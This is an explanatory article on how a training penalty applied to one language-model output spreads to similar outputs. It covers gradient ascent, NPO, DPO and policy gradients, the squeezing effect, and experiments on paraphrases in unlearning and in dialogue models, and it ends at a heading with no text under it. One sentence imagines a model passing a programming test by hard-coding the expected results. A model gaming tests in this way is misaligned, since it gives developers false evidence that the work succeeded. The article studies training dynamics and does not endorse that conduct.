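# How far a penalty on one output of a language model spreads to similar outputs

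## What is a penalty on one output, and what would count as its spread?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the size of that vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. From a prompt $x$ and the part of the response that already exists, $y_{<t}$, the model computes one score (a logit) $z_v$ for every token $v$. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

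$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, of which large models have billions. To produce text, the program draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens is therefore a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

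Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually work with their logarithms, which turn products into sums. With natural logarithms, a fall of 2.3 in log-probability means a response has become about ten times less likely.

Training changes $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is a list with one entry per parameter, and it points in the direction that raises the log-probability of $y$ fastest. Ordinary supervised training takes a small step in that direction for each text in the training set. A penalty is a step the other way: a training update that lowers the probability of a given output for a given prompt. Both fit one template,

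$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, c \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $c$ is positive for a reward and negative for a penalty. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, calls $c$ the "gradient coefficient" and fits supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning into the same form. The methods then differ in where $y$ comes from and in what sets $c$. But the same parameters produce every other output as well, so a step aimed at one response can move the probabilities of many.

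### The penalties and their formulas

In reinforcement learning the model produces a response, a scorer gives it a reward $R(x,y)$, and training raises the expected reward, $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of $J$ is an average over the model's own samples, with each sample's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ weighted by its reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise in this average without changing its expected value, provided that the baseline does not depend on the response. The difference is an estimate of the advantage $A$, which measures how much better or worse a response did than usual. This gives the policy gradient:

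$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

A response with a negative advantage receives a penalty. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common variant, the model produces several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight responses are right, and the reward is +1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58 and each right one has +1.73. If all eight were wrong, every advantage would be zero and no response would receive a penalty.

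GRPO and its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limit how far one batch of samples can push the model's probabilities. Both compare the current probability of an output with its probability when the model produced it. Once a penalised output has lost more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that earlier probability, say 20 per cent, its gradient becomes zero. Implementations usually apply this limit token by token.

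Gradient ascent is cruder. Its main use is in unlearning, where developers want a model to lose particular texts that it has already learned. Supervised training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and gradient ascent reverses the sign. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the loss over the forget set, the collection of examples to remove, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

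Minimising it means stepping with $c = -1$. The loss has no lower bound, because a log-probability can fall forever.

For one sample and one step, this penalty differs from a negative reward only in scale. *S-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models, derives the case of a positive reward. With one response per group, a fixed reward $r$ in place of the advantage, and no term that holds the model near its starting point, the GRPO loss is $-r\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update. Its gradient at the starting point is $-r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With $r = 1$ this is the supervised gradient. With $r = -k$ it is $k$ times the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$, and changing the learning rate can compensate for the factor $k$.

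Reinforcement learning penalises only what the model produces, so an output that becomes rare during training mostly escapes further penalties. If its probability is one in a million, it is penalised about once in a million samples. Gradient ascent penalises the same text at full strength on every pass, however unlikely that text has become.

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimisation (NPO) to weaken the push as it succeeds. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

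$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one times a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta},$$

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the output becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$, an output that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability receives about 18 per cent of the push that gradient ascent would give it; with $\beta = 0.1$ it still receives 89 per cent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to its logarithm.

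Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs: a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define an implicit reward $\hat{r}(y) = \beta \log\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$ and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\hat{r}(y_w) - \hat{r}(y_l)\right)\right],$$

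where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. The rejected half of the resulting update is a penalty with $c = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w))$, and the preferred half is a reward of exactly the same size. Both fade once the model has moved clearly towards the preferred response. The penalty in DPO thus never acts alone, and any change in a third response mixes the effects of the two halves.

| Method | Coefficient $c$ on the penalised output | When the penalty fades |
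|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | $A$, when negative | Once the output is rare in samples; with clipping, also within a batch |
| Gradient ascent | $-1$ | Never |
| NPO | $-W$ | As the output falls below its original probability |
| DPO, rejected half | $-\beta\,\sigma(\hat{r}(y_l) - \hat{r}(y_w))$ | As the preferred response gains on the rejected one |

The source of the penalised text matters as much as the coefficient. Outputs are on-policy if they are sampled from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. Lambert points out that usage varies. In reinforcement learning, on-policy strictly means sampled from the current version of the model, while people who work on preference training often call data on-policy if it came from the same model just before that stage began. DPO can use either kind of data, and developers often reuse public collections of pairs that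 another model produced. Off-policy text is often unlikely under the penalised model, but unlearning deals with fixed texts that the model may have nearly memorised.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, mostly works by raising the probability of a substitute answer, such as a polite refusal. Unlearning has a close counterpart, in which the loss is $-\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$ and $\tilde{y}$ is a reply like "I don't know". The coefficient is then positive. The harmful answer becomes less likely because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. If a refusal has 99 per cent of the probability, all other answers share the remaining 1 per cent. A pure penalty lowers the probability of an output without specifying what should replace it.

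### Why a penalty has to reach beyond its target

A language model almost never repeats a long response word for word. Suppose a response has 500 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 0.9, which is generous. The chance of drawing the same response again is $0.9^{500}$, or about one in $10^{23}$. A penalty that removed only this string would make no difference that any user could notice.

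Yet penalties alone can improve a model. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, penalising wrong answers and never rewarding right ones. The model then solved 94.0 per cent of problems in a separate test set at the first attempt, against 93.9 per cent when trained with GRPO, which used both right and wrong answers. The penalised answers were to other problems, so the improvement on the test set had to come from spread. This was probably an easy case, though, because the same model already scored 94.5 per cent in its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The penalties may therefore have brought out an existing ability rather than built a new one.

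In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that unlearning should make the model give low probability to the forget set and to rephrasings of it, while leaving its behavior on everything else unchanged. A penalty can therefore spread too little, suppressing only the exact wording, or too far, damaging the model's behavior on text that isn't a rephrasing.

### Where spread can go

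Spread is any change, whether a rise or a fall, that a penalty causes in outputs, prompts or behaviours that received no penalty. If the penalised output becomes less likely and little else changes, the result is local suppression.

An example from TOFU, an unlearning benchmark built on biographies of 200 fictitious authors, helps to separate the directions. One question is which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in, and the answer the model should forget is that she writes her books in English to reach a global audience.

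The closest outputs to check for spread are other answers to the same question. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so the other answers together gain whatever probability the penalised answer loses. The answers the model already favoured often gain the most, which researchers call the squeezing effect.

The same content can also come up under other prompts. Someone might reword the question, ask it in French, or ask whether a reader in London would need a translation of Hsiao's novels. Probabilities have to sum to one only within a single prompt, so that rule doesn't determine whether a penalty under the original prompt makes the fact less likely, more likely or equally likely under the others.

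Finally, spread can reach other tasks where the model could behave the same way. For example, a developer might penalise one program that passes a test by hard-coding the expected results, hoping the model will also stop cheating on other tests in other programming languages, where almost none of the code would look the same.

All of this invites the thought that a penalty reaches outputs that are "similar" to its target, but similarity has several meanings:

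- Token similarity is overlap in wording. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, give the pair "I'm doing great today" and "I'm doing great yesterday", which differ in a single word.
- Embedding similarity is closeness between the vectors by which a model represents two texts.
- Gradient similarity is the inner product or cosine of two outputs' gradients, and it is high when training on either output would move the parameters in nearly the same direction.
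- Behavioural similarity is likeness in what two outputs do or achieve, whatever their wording.

Two outputs can be similar in one way but not in another. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), a paper on training with several responses per prompt, gives the example of two answers in mathematics or code that share few words but follow the same algorithm.

### How to measure it

The most direct way to measure spread is to compute the log-probability of a text that received no penalty, such as a paraphrase, before and after training. This measurement is exact and works even for outputs too rare to appear in a sample. However, the experimenter has to choose which texts to test. A model can express one fact in many ways, and a fall in the probability of three paraphrases doesn't show whether the others became less likely too.

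Sampling avoids that choice. The experimenter draws many responses and counts how often the unwanted content appears. With enough draws, the frequency of a response approaches its probability. To count meanings instead of strings, the experimenter can group responses that entail each other, as *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) describes in a study of uncertainty in language models. However, a thousand samples will usually miss anything much rarer than one in a thousand.

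The remaining option is to ask a judge, a person or another language model, whether a response still has the original meaning. Li and colleagues had a language model rate unlearned responses from 0 to 5, both for how far their meaning had moved from the original and for whether they still read as natural language. A judge can recognise a paraphrase that nobody listed in advance, but its ratings depend on its instructions, and it can make mistakes.

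The question about Hsiao's language shows how far these measures can disagree. After Li and colleagues applied NPO to a small Llama model, the original answer's score on the benchmark's probability measure fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between the model's reply and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20. Both scores suggest that the fact was nearly gone, but the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." A judge of meaning would have found the fact intact in that reply, even though a count of the exact original sentence would have found nothing. On another question, gradient ascent drove the same scores to zero, and the model's whole reply was the word "always" repeated.

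## What does one penalty step do to the probabilities of other outputs?

For a single small step, one number settles whether another output becomes more or less likely. Write $g(y \mid x)$ for the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. A penalty with $c = -1$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g(y \mid x)$. Now take any other output $y'$, under the same prompt or a different one. To first order, its log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the parameters:

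$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \langle g(y' \mid x'),\, g(y \mid x) \rangle$$

The inner product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. The penalty on $y$ makes $y'$ less likely if the inner product is positive and more likely if it is negative. The penalised output itself always becomes less likely, because the inner product of a gradient with itself is its squared length. A penalty on $y'$ would change the log-probability of $y$ by the same amount as a penalty on $y$ changes that of $y'$.

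For any one prompt, the first-order changes in the outputs' log-probabilities must add up to zero when each is weighted by the probability of its output.

### What couples two outputs

The inner product mixes several causes. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, separate them. Take responses of a single token, and let $x_u$ be the prompt used in the update and $x_o$ the prompt under which someone observes the effect. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the changes in all $V$ log-probabilities at $x_o$ are

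$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; A(x_o)\; K(x_o, x_u)\; G(x_u, y).$$

This follows from the chain rule, because the parameters affect the probabilities only through the logits. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

$G$ is the residual, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at $x_u$. For ordinary supervised training it is $\pi - e_y$, where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 at token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. A penalty reverses the sign, so it pushes the penalised token's logit down by $1 - \pi_y$ and pushes each other token's logit up by that token's own probability. For example, it pushes up the logit of a token with probability 0.7 seventy times as much as that of a token with probability 0.01.

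$K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is a $V \times V$ matrix that determines how an update on one text affects the logits for another. Each entry is the inner product of two logits' gradients, one taken at $x_o$ and one at $x_u$. Ren and Sutherland illustrate it with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for other images of 4s, and also for images of other digits that the network represented similarly, such as some 9s. It hardly affected dissimilar images. A penalty would reverse the direction of these changes.

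$A$ is the softmax term, $I - \mathbf{1}\pi^\top$. It subtracts the probability-weighted average of the logit changes from each individual change. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, writes the same step in terms of probabilities:

$$\Delta \pi_i \approx \pi_i \Big( \Delta z_i - \sum_j \pi_j \Delta z_j \Big)$$

So an output can lose probability even though its logit rose, if the average logit rose more.

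Of the three terms, only the kernel reflects similarity between texts. The residual depends on the loss and the current probabilities, and the softmax term depends only on the current probabilities. These two terms would change the probabilities of other outputs even if the outputs had nothing in common.

### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a model chooses between three complete answers to one prompt, P, Q and R. Q is a paraphrase of P, and R says something unrelated. Each answer $i$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi_i$ of length one, and its logit is $z_i = \theta \cdot \phi_i$. The kernel entry for two answers is then the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. The cosine is $s$ between P and Q, and 0 between R and each of the others.

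Suppose P has probability 0.5, the other two outputs have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and training penalises P. First let $s = 0$, which means the model treats the paraphrase as having nothing in common with P. The logits change by $-0.5\eta$, $+0.3\eta$ and $+0.2\eta$. The probability-weighted average of these changes is $[0.5(-0.5) + 0.3(0.3) + 0.2(0.2)]\eta = -0.12\eta$. Subtracting this average from each logit change gives the change in that output's log-probability.

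| Starting probabilities (P, Q, R), with $s = 0$ | Change in | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | logit | $-0.5\eta$ | $+0.3\eta$ | $+0.2\eta$ |
| | log-probability | $-0.38\eta$ | $+0.42\eta$ | $+0.32\eta$ |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.7 | logit | $-0.95\eta$ | $+0.25\eta$ | $+0.7\eta$ |
| | log-probability | $-1.455\eta$ | $-0.255\eta$ | $+0.195\eta$ |

In the first case the paraphrase gains more than the unrelated answer, simply because it was more likely to begin with.

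Now let P and Q have features in common. Part of the downward push on P reaches Q, whose logit changes by $-(0.5s - 0.3)\eta$. The weighted average stays at $-0.12\eta$, so the log-probability of Q changes by

$$-(0.5s - 0.42)\,\eta.$$

Q falls only if $s$ exceeds 0.84. A paraphrase with a cosine of 0.7, which most people would call similar, still becomes more likely. The coupling weakens the penalty on P, because the upward push on Q also raises P. The log-probability of P changes by $-(0.38 - 0.3s)\eta$, so at $s = 0.84$ it falls only about a third as much as at $s = 0$. The 0.84 threshold depends on the starting probabilities.

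The second case in the table shows how much the starting probabilities matter. P now has a probability of only 0.05 and R has 0.7, and again no two answers share any features. The logit of Q rises, but the average logit rises twice as much, by $0.505\eta$, so Q loses probability. Only R, which the model already favoured, gains. An unrelated answer with the same starting probability as Q would have fallen just as much, so the fall in Q, a paraphrase of P, is not evidence that the penalty generalised from P to its meaning.

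In a real model, where would a positive $s$ come from? A language model computes its logits by multiplying a feature vector for the text so far, $\phi$, by an output matrix $W$ with one row per token. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, splits the kernel accordingly:

$$K = \langle \phi_o, \phi_u \rangle\, I \;+\; W\, \frac{\partial \phi_o}{\partial \theta^{\phi}} \left(\frac{\partial \phi_u}{\partial \theta^{\phi}}\right)^{\!\top} W^\top$$

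The first part comes from changes to $W$, and the second from changes to $\theta^\phi$, the parameters in the earlier layers. The first part is a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, so it couples each token only to itself. Through this part, a penalty on "big" pushes down only "big", and "large" gets the same small upward push as any other token of equal probability. The penalty can push down a synonym only through the second part, where tokens with similar rows in $W$ can have large kernel entries.

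The first part of the update does spread a penalty to other prompts, but the spread follows wording and has little to do with meaning. Tomihari measured the cosine between the feature vectors of different samples and found means of 0.606 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 in Qwen2.5-3B, two models with about three billion parameters each. If the vectors are equally long, changing a token's logit in one context changes it in another by roughly 60 per cent as much, on average. (These cosines compare contexts, not competing answers, so they can't be compared with the threshold of 0.84.) Tomihari also proved that when the inner products of features are never negative, this part of a rewarded update raises the sampled token more than any other token in every context. With a negative reward, the penalised token instead falls the most in every context.

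### The squeezing effect

The second case shows what Ren and Sutherland named the squeezing effect, in its stronger form: the favourite takes probability from other outputs as well as from the penalised one. When the outputs share no features, the worked example reduces to a short formula. For any output $i$ other than the penalised output P,

$$\Delta \log \pi_i \approx \eta\,(\pi_i + \pi_P - S), \qquad S = \sum_j \pi_j^2.$$

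$S$ is the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same output. It is close to 0 when the probability is spread over many outputs and close to 1 when one output has nearly all of it. Any other output gains probability if its own probability plus that of the penalised output exceeds $S$, and loses probability otherwise. In the second case $S$ is 0.555 and the sum for Q is only $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$, so Q loses probability.

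Ren and Sutherland prove two facts about a simple classifier in which training changes only the output layer and the features of the input stay fixed. The penalised class always loses probability, and the most likely of the remaining classes always gains. The proof needs no approximation. A step changes the logits by $\Delta z_i$, and the ratio of new to old probability is

$$\frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}}{\pi_i} = \frac{e^{\Delta z_i}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, e^{\Delta z_j}}.$$

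The denominator is the probability-weighted average of the factors $e^{\Delta z_j}$, so a class's probability rises exactly when its factor is above that average. Only the penalised class's logit falls, so its factor is the smallest and its probability must fall. Among the other classes, the most probable one has the largest logit increase and therefore the largest factor, so its probability must rise. These results hold for steps of any size.

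The effect on the other classes is less certain. Ren and Sutherland describe three trends, but don't claim that they always hold. Likely classes tend to gain probability while unlikely ones lose it. Squeezing also tends to be stronger when the model's probabilities are more concentrated, and when the penalised class was already unlikely. The first-order formula contains all three trends, as the effects of a larger $\pi_i$, a larger $S$ and a smaller $\pi_P$, respectively.

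They also ran the classifier with 50 classes and one large step. When all classes had probabilities near 0.02, the penalised class lost a lot of probability and the others gained about equally. In the next run, classes 5 to 11 started out more likely than the rest, and the penalty was applied to class 11, the most likely class. Classes 6, 9 and 10 gained most of the probability it lost, and the rest barely changed. Finally, they kept the same starting probabilities but penalised class 42, whose probability was about $10^{-5}$. The probability of class 11 rose sharply and all the others fell, including those of classes 6, 9 and 10, which had gained in the previous run. The pattern was more obvious with 1,000 classes.

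Others have found the same behaviour in similar toy models. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, first trained a three-class model towards class 0 and then penalised class 1. The probability of class 2, which was never penalised, fell along with that of class 1, and only class 0 became more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces Ren and Sutherland's cases and attributes the effect to the softmax alone, since the toy model has no language, sequences or deep network. However, its model almost stopped updating in the case where the penalised class was unlikely. An output that already has nearly all the probability can't gain much more, even while rare outputs become many times rarer.

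A penalty that is harmless at first can turn into squeezing as training repeats it. In the first worked case, with $s = 0$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the exact probabilities of Q and R both rise at first. After four steps, R has risen from 0.20 to 0.29, Q has reached 0.59 and P has fallen to 0.12. R falls from the fifth step on, and after eight steps the probabilities are 0.006 for P, 0.83 for Q and 0.17 for R. R ends lower than it started even though training never penalised it, and Q, the paraphrase of the penalised answer, has most of the probability.

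Luo and colleagues explain why such runs speed up. Ordinary training shrinks the gap between the model's probabilities and the target. In each direction of logit space, one step multiplies the gap by about $1 - \eta\mu\lambda$, where $\mu$ is the squared length of the features and $\lambda$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. A penalty changes this factor to about $1 + \eta\mu\lambda$, so the gap grows at every step, fastest in the directions where the curvature is greatest. A larger gap then makes the next update larger.

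### Why unlikely targets make it worse

Probabilities sum to 1, so when the most likely unpenalised output gains probability, other outputs must lose the same amount in total. If the penalised output has a probability of 0.5, its loss can be large enough for every other output to gain. But an output with a probability of $10^{-5}$ has almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the gain comes from other unpenalised outputs.

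A penalty step lowers the penalised output's logit by $(1 - \pi_P)\eta$, which grows as the output's probability $\pi_P$ shrinks, and it also raises the other logits. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for why the other logits rise. An output becomes less likely if its own logit falls or if the softmax denominator grows, and raising the largest logit increases the denominator fastest. The gradient of the log-probability combines both changes. When the penalised output is very rare, increasing the denominator has large effects on all the other outputs.

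Off-policy training often penalizes such unlikely text, whereas on-policy training penalizes an output less often as it becomes less likely. In the second worked case, the model would sample P once in twenty draws, so the expected change in Q from penalties on P is about $-0.013\eta$ per draw instead of $-0.255\eta$. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the matching formula for training that lowers the probability of a wrong token directly, rather than its logarithm. The logit of each alternative token $k$ then rises in proportion to $\pi(y_{\text{err}})\,\pi(k)$. The most likely alternatives still gain most, but all the increases shrink to zero as the wrong token's probability does.

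DPO's penalty also shrinks, but perhaps too late. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that handle images and text, many rejected responses are already improbable but still receive a penalty large enough to do damage. The paper proposes multiplying the rejected half of the comparison by a weight that approaches zero as the model's average log-probability for that response falls. *Gradient-Gated DPO* also shrinks the gradient for extremely improbable targets.

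Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real language models during off-policy DPO. At each position of the preferred response, they took the log-probability of the token that was currently most likely under the model, then added these up. Over eight epochs, or passes through the data, the sum rose from −113 to −63. Meanwhile, the log-probabilities of the preferred response, the rejected response and paraphrases of both fell, as probability moved to the model's most likely tokens.

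Ren and Sutherland tested the role of unlikely targets most directly by changing the training before DPO. Normally a model first learns from the preferred responses alone. They trained a second copy of Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the rejected responses, which made the rejected ones likely, and then ran the same DPO on both copies. In the second copy, the most likely tokens gained probability more slowly and other responses lost it more slowly, as the theory predicts. After four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5-Turbo, used as a judge, preferred the second copy's answers in 69 per cent of comparisons and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 60 per cent, although both had slightly preferred the first copy before DPO. The measured probabilities are better evidence than the judges' verdicts, because the second copy was also trained on more text and Claude's preference fell to 54 per cent after six epochs.

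### From one step to a training run

The gradient rule ignores terms in $\eta^2$. In the second worked case with $\eta = 0.1$, it predicts that the log-probability of Q falls by 0.0255, and the exact fall is 0.0262. With $\eta = 1$, it predicts 0.255, and the exact fall is 0.310, about a fifth more. Tomihari argues that the error is negligible for reinforcement learning because developers use small learning rates and cap the size of the gradient. But training takes thousands of steps, and each one changes the probabilities and gradients that determine the next.

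Ren and Sutherland assume that the kernel keeps its relative pattern throughout training, which lets them draw conclusions about a whole run. If a penalty on one text affects a second text more than a third, they assume it continues to do so. In the digit classifier, they could compute the kernel directly. Its overall size changed a great deal, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable after the first few dozen epochs. Language models require too much computation for this, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the kernel for a single pair of positions already has 2.5 billion entries. They instead tracked a lower bound on the kernel's size, averaged over types of response, and found that it was relatively stable in both supervised training and DPO. This supports the assumption for broad categories such as "paraphrases of the rejected answer" in models of up to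 2.8 billion parameters, but it is weaker evidence for individual pairs of sentences.

The largest simplification is treating each response as a single token. For longer responses, the change at each position of the observed response is a sum of contributions from every position of the penalised one, so two responses of 500 tokens have 250,000 pairs of positions. The kernel then depends on the words of both responses as well as on the prompts. The calculation also feeds the model a fixed text and computes the probability of each next token. When the model writes freely, an early change leads it into contexts that the calculation doesn't cover. Squeezing also happens separately at each position, and the most likely tokens at successive positions of a fixed sentence may not form a sentence when put together.

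Sequences also matter when a reward accompanies the penalty, as in DPO. If both act on the same prediction with equal strength, the $\pi$ terms in their residuals cancel: $(e_{y_l} - \pi) + (\pi - e_{y_w}) = e_{y_l} - e_{y_w}$. Only the logits of the penalised and rewarded tokens change, and the update no longer systematically pushes probability towards the model's favourite token. Tuan and Wang reach the same result for positions where the two responses have different tokens but the model's predictions are nearly the same. This calculation implies that DPO should hardly squeeze probability into the favourite, but Ren and Sutherland's measurements show that it does.

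Ren's explanation is that the reward and penalty cancel less as the response goes on. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one begins "I don't believe", the model is soon predicting from different contexts, and from then on no equal reward offsets the penalty. He tested the idea in a toy model with 16 tokens that predicts each token from the one before. The rewarded and penalised sequences were random and equally long, and the rewards and penalties were equally strong. Rewards alone made the predictions flatter, because they raised a different token each time. Rewards and penalties together made the predictions more concentrated, because the penalties kept raising the most likely tokens, wherever they fell. Random sequences are very different from language, but the result shows that squeezing can persist even when every penalty comes with a matching reward. Squeezing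 can then lower the probability of the preferred answer too, which is one way likelihood displacement can happen.

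## Do paraphrases of a penalised output become less likely or more likely?

Experiments have found both. In small dialogue models and in preference training, rewordings of a penalised sentence became less likely. In unlearning, the rewordings that were already most likely became more likely. The theory allows either result. What a paraphrase shares with the penalised text makes it less likely, while the squeezing effect can make it more likely if the model already gives it a high probability. Three experiments tracked paraphrases or close variants directly, but they differ in so many ways that the reason for their disagreement isn't obvious.

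### Rude replies in small dialogue models

The earliest of these experiments used models far smaller than today's. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, trained recurrent networks with a single hidden layer of 600 units on dialogue from Ubuntu technical-support chats, telephone conversations (Switchboard) and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). They wrote 500 malicious replies to penalise, such as "you are stupid", and 500 similar replies that they never penalised, such as "you are so stupid".

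The models rarely gave malicious replies to ordinary messages, so He and Glass searched for messages that would provoke them. For each malicious sentence, an algorithm swapped words in the message one at a time to make the sentence as probable as possible. On Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, the sentence counted as a hit if every word in it then had a higher log-probability than the average word of a real reply. On Switchboard, only the average across its words had to be higher. Training penalised each hit until it no longer met the criterion, and paired every penalty with an ordinary reward for a normal piece of dialogue. He and Glass repeated the search and training for 20 rounds in all.

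| Hit rate on the 500 held-out sentences | Ubuntu | Switchboard | OpenSubtitles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6% | 27.6% | 36.6% |
| After penalising 500 sentences | 2.0% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| After penalising 500 more paraphrases of them | 1.4% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| After penalising 2,000 more paraphrases of them | 0% | 2.6% | 6.0% |

The penalties clearly spread to the held-out sentences, but had a weaker effect on them. On Switchboard, the hit rate for the penalised sentences fell by 86 per cent, from 27.8 to 3.8, while the rate for the held-out sentences fell by about half. Adding machine-written paraphrases to the penalised list closed most of that gap. But the longer lists also meant more penalties, so part of the improvement may come from more training rather than more varied wording.

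It is unclear how much of this effect depends on meaning, because the held-out sentences mostly reuse the distinctive words of the penalised ones. For example, "you are broken" has the counterpart "are you broken", and "you shut up" has "can you shut up". The penalties also acted strongly on single words. He and Glass found that frequent words in the malicious list sometimes became improbable even in normal conversation, especially when the reward for ordinary dialogue was weak. They fixed this by no longer penalising "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the marker that ends a sentence, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" received a penalty. With this change, the models' ten most likely replies to ordinary messages overlapped by more than 90 per cent with those from before the penalties.

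This fits Tomihari's result that one part of an update pushes the same token down in every context. If a penalty makes "stupid" less likely everywhere, every held-out insult containing "stupid" becomes less likely, whether or not the network represents it as similar to the penalised insults. A comparison with harmless sentences containing the same words could have shown whether the effect came from shared words or similar representations, but the experiment by He and Glass didn't include one. The hit rate is also coarse, because it counts a sentence just below the threshold the same as one the model would never produce. A failed search also doesn't prove that no message would provoke the insult.

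### Rewordings of a rejected answer

Ren and Sutherland measured log-probabilities directly, in larger models and with real preference data. They ran off-policy DPO on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two Qwen1.5 models, using 5,000 preference pairs from each of two public datasets. For 500 of the training prompts, they had ChatGPT rewrite the preferred and rejected answers in two ways. One instruction asked for different words with the same meaning, and the other asked for the same format with as different a meaning as possible. The second kind of rewrite would have been a useful control, but in the example that Ren and Sutherland print, ChatGPT kept the meaning both times. The rejected answer in that example and both of its rewrites offer more help if the user describes the situation.

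All the rewordings lost probability during DPO. The rejected answer lost it fastest, followed by its rewordings, then the rewordings of the preferred answer, and finally the preferred answer itself. This order held on both collections, in three Pythia models and the smaller Qwen model. Meanwhile, the model's top tokens gained probability, as expected from the squeezing effect.

The fall alone is weak evidence that the penalty spread to the meaning of the rejected answer, because answers to unrelated questions and randomly shuffled words also became less likely. The difference between the two sets of rewordings is more informative. ChatGPT wrote both, so its style can't explain why one set fell faster. But DPO also rewards the preferred answer, which should slow the fall of that answer's rewordings. The difference therefore combines the effects of the reward and the penalty. Ren and Sutherland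 didn't test the penalty alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Style also mattered in separate supervised runs, where training on one text by ChatGPT raised the probability of other texts by ChatGPT, almost regardless of their content. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a language model's favourite phrases work like a fingerprint. They also found that, during supervised training, rewordings meant to keep the format usually had higher probabilities than those meant to keep the meaning, and inferred that format may matter more than meaning. That conclusion is shaky, given how ChatGPT handled its instructions. The fingerprint result is firmer, and it means that training on one answer can make another more likely even when a reader would see little in common between them.

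### Rewordings the model was about to give

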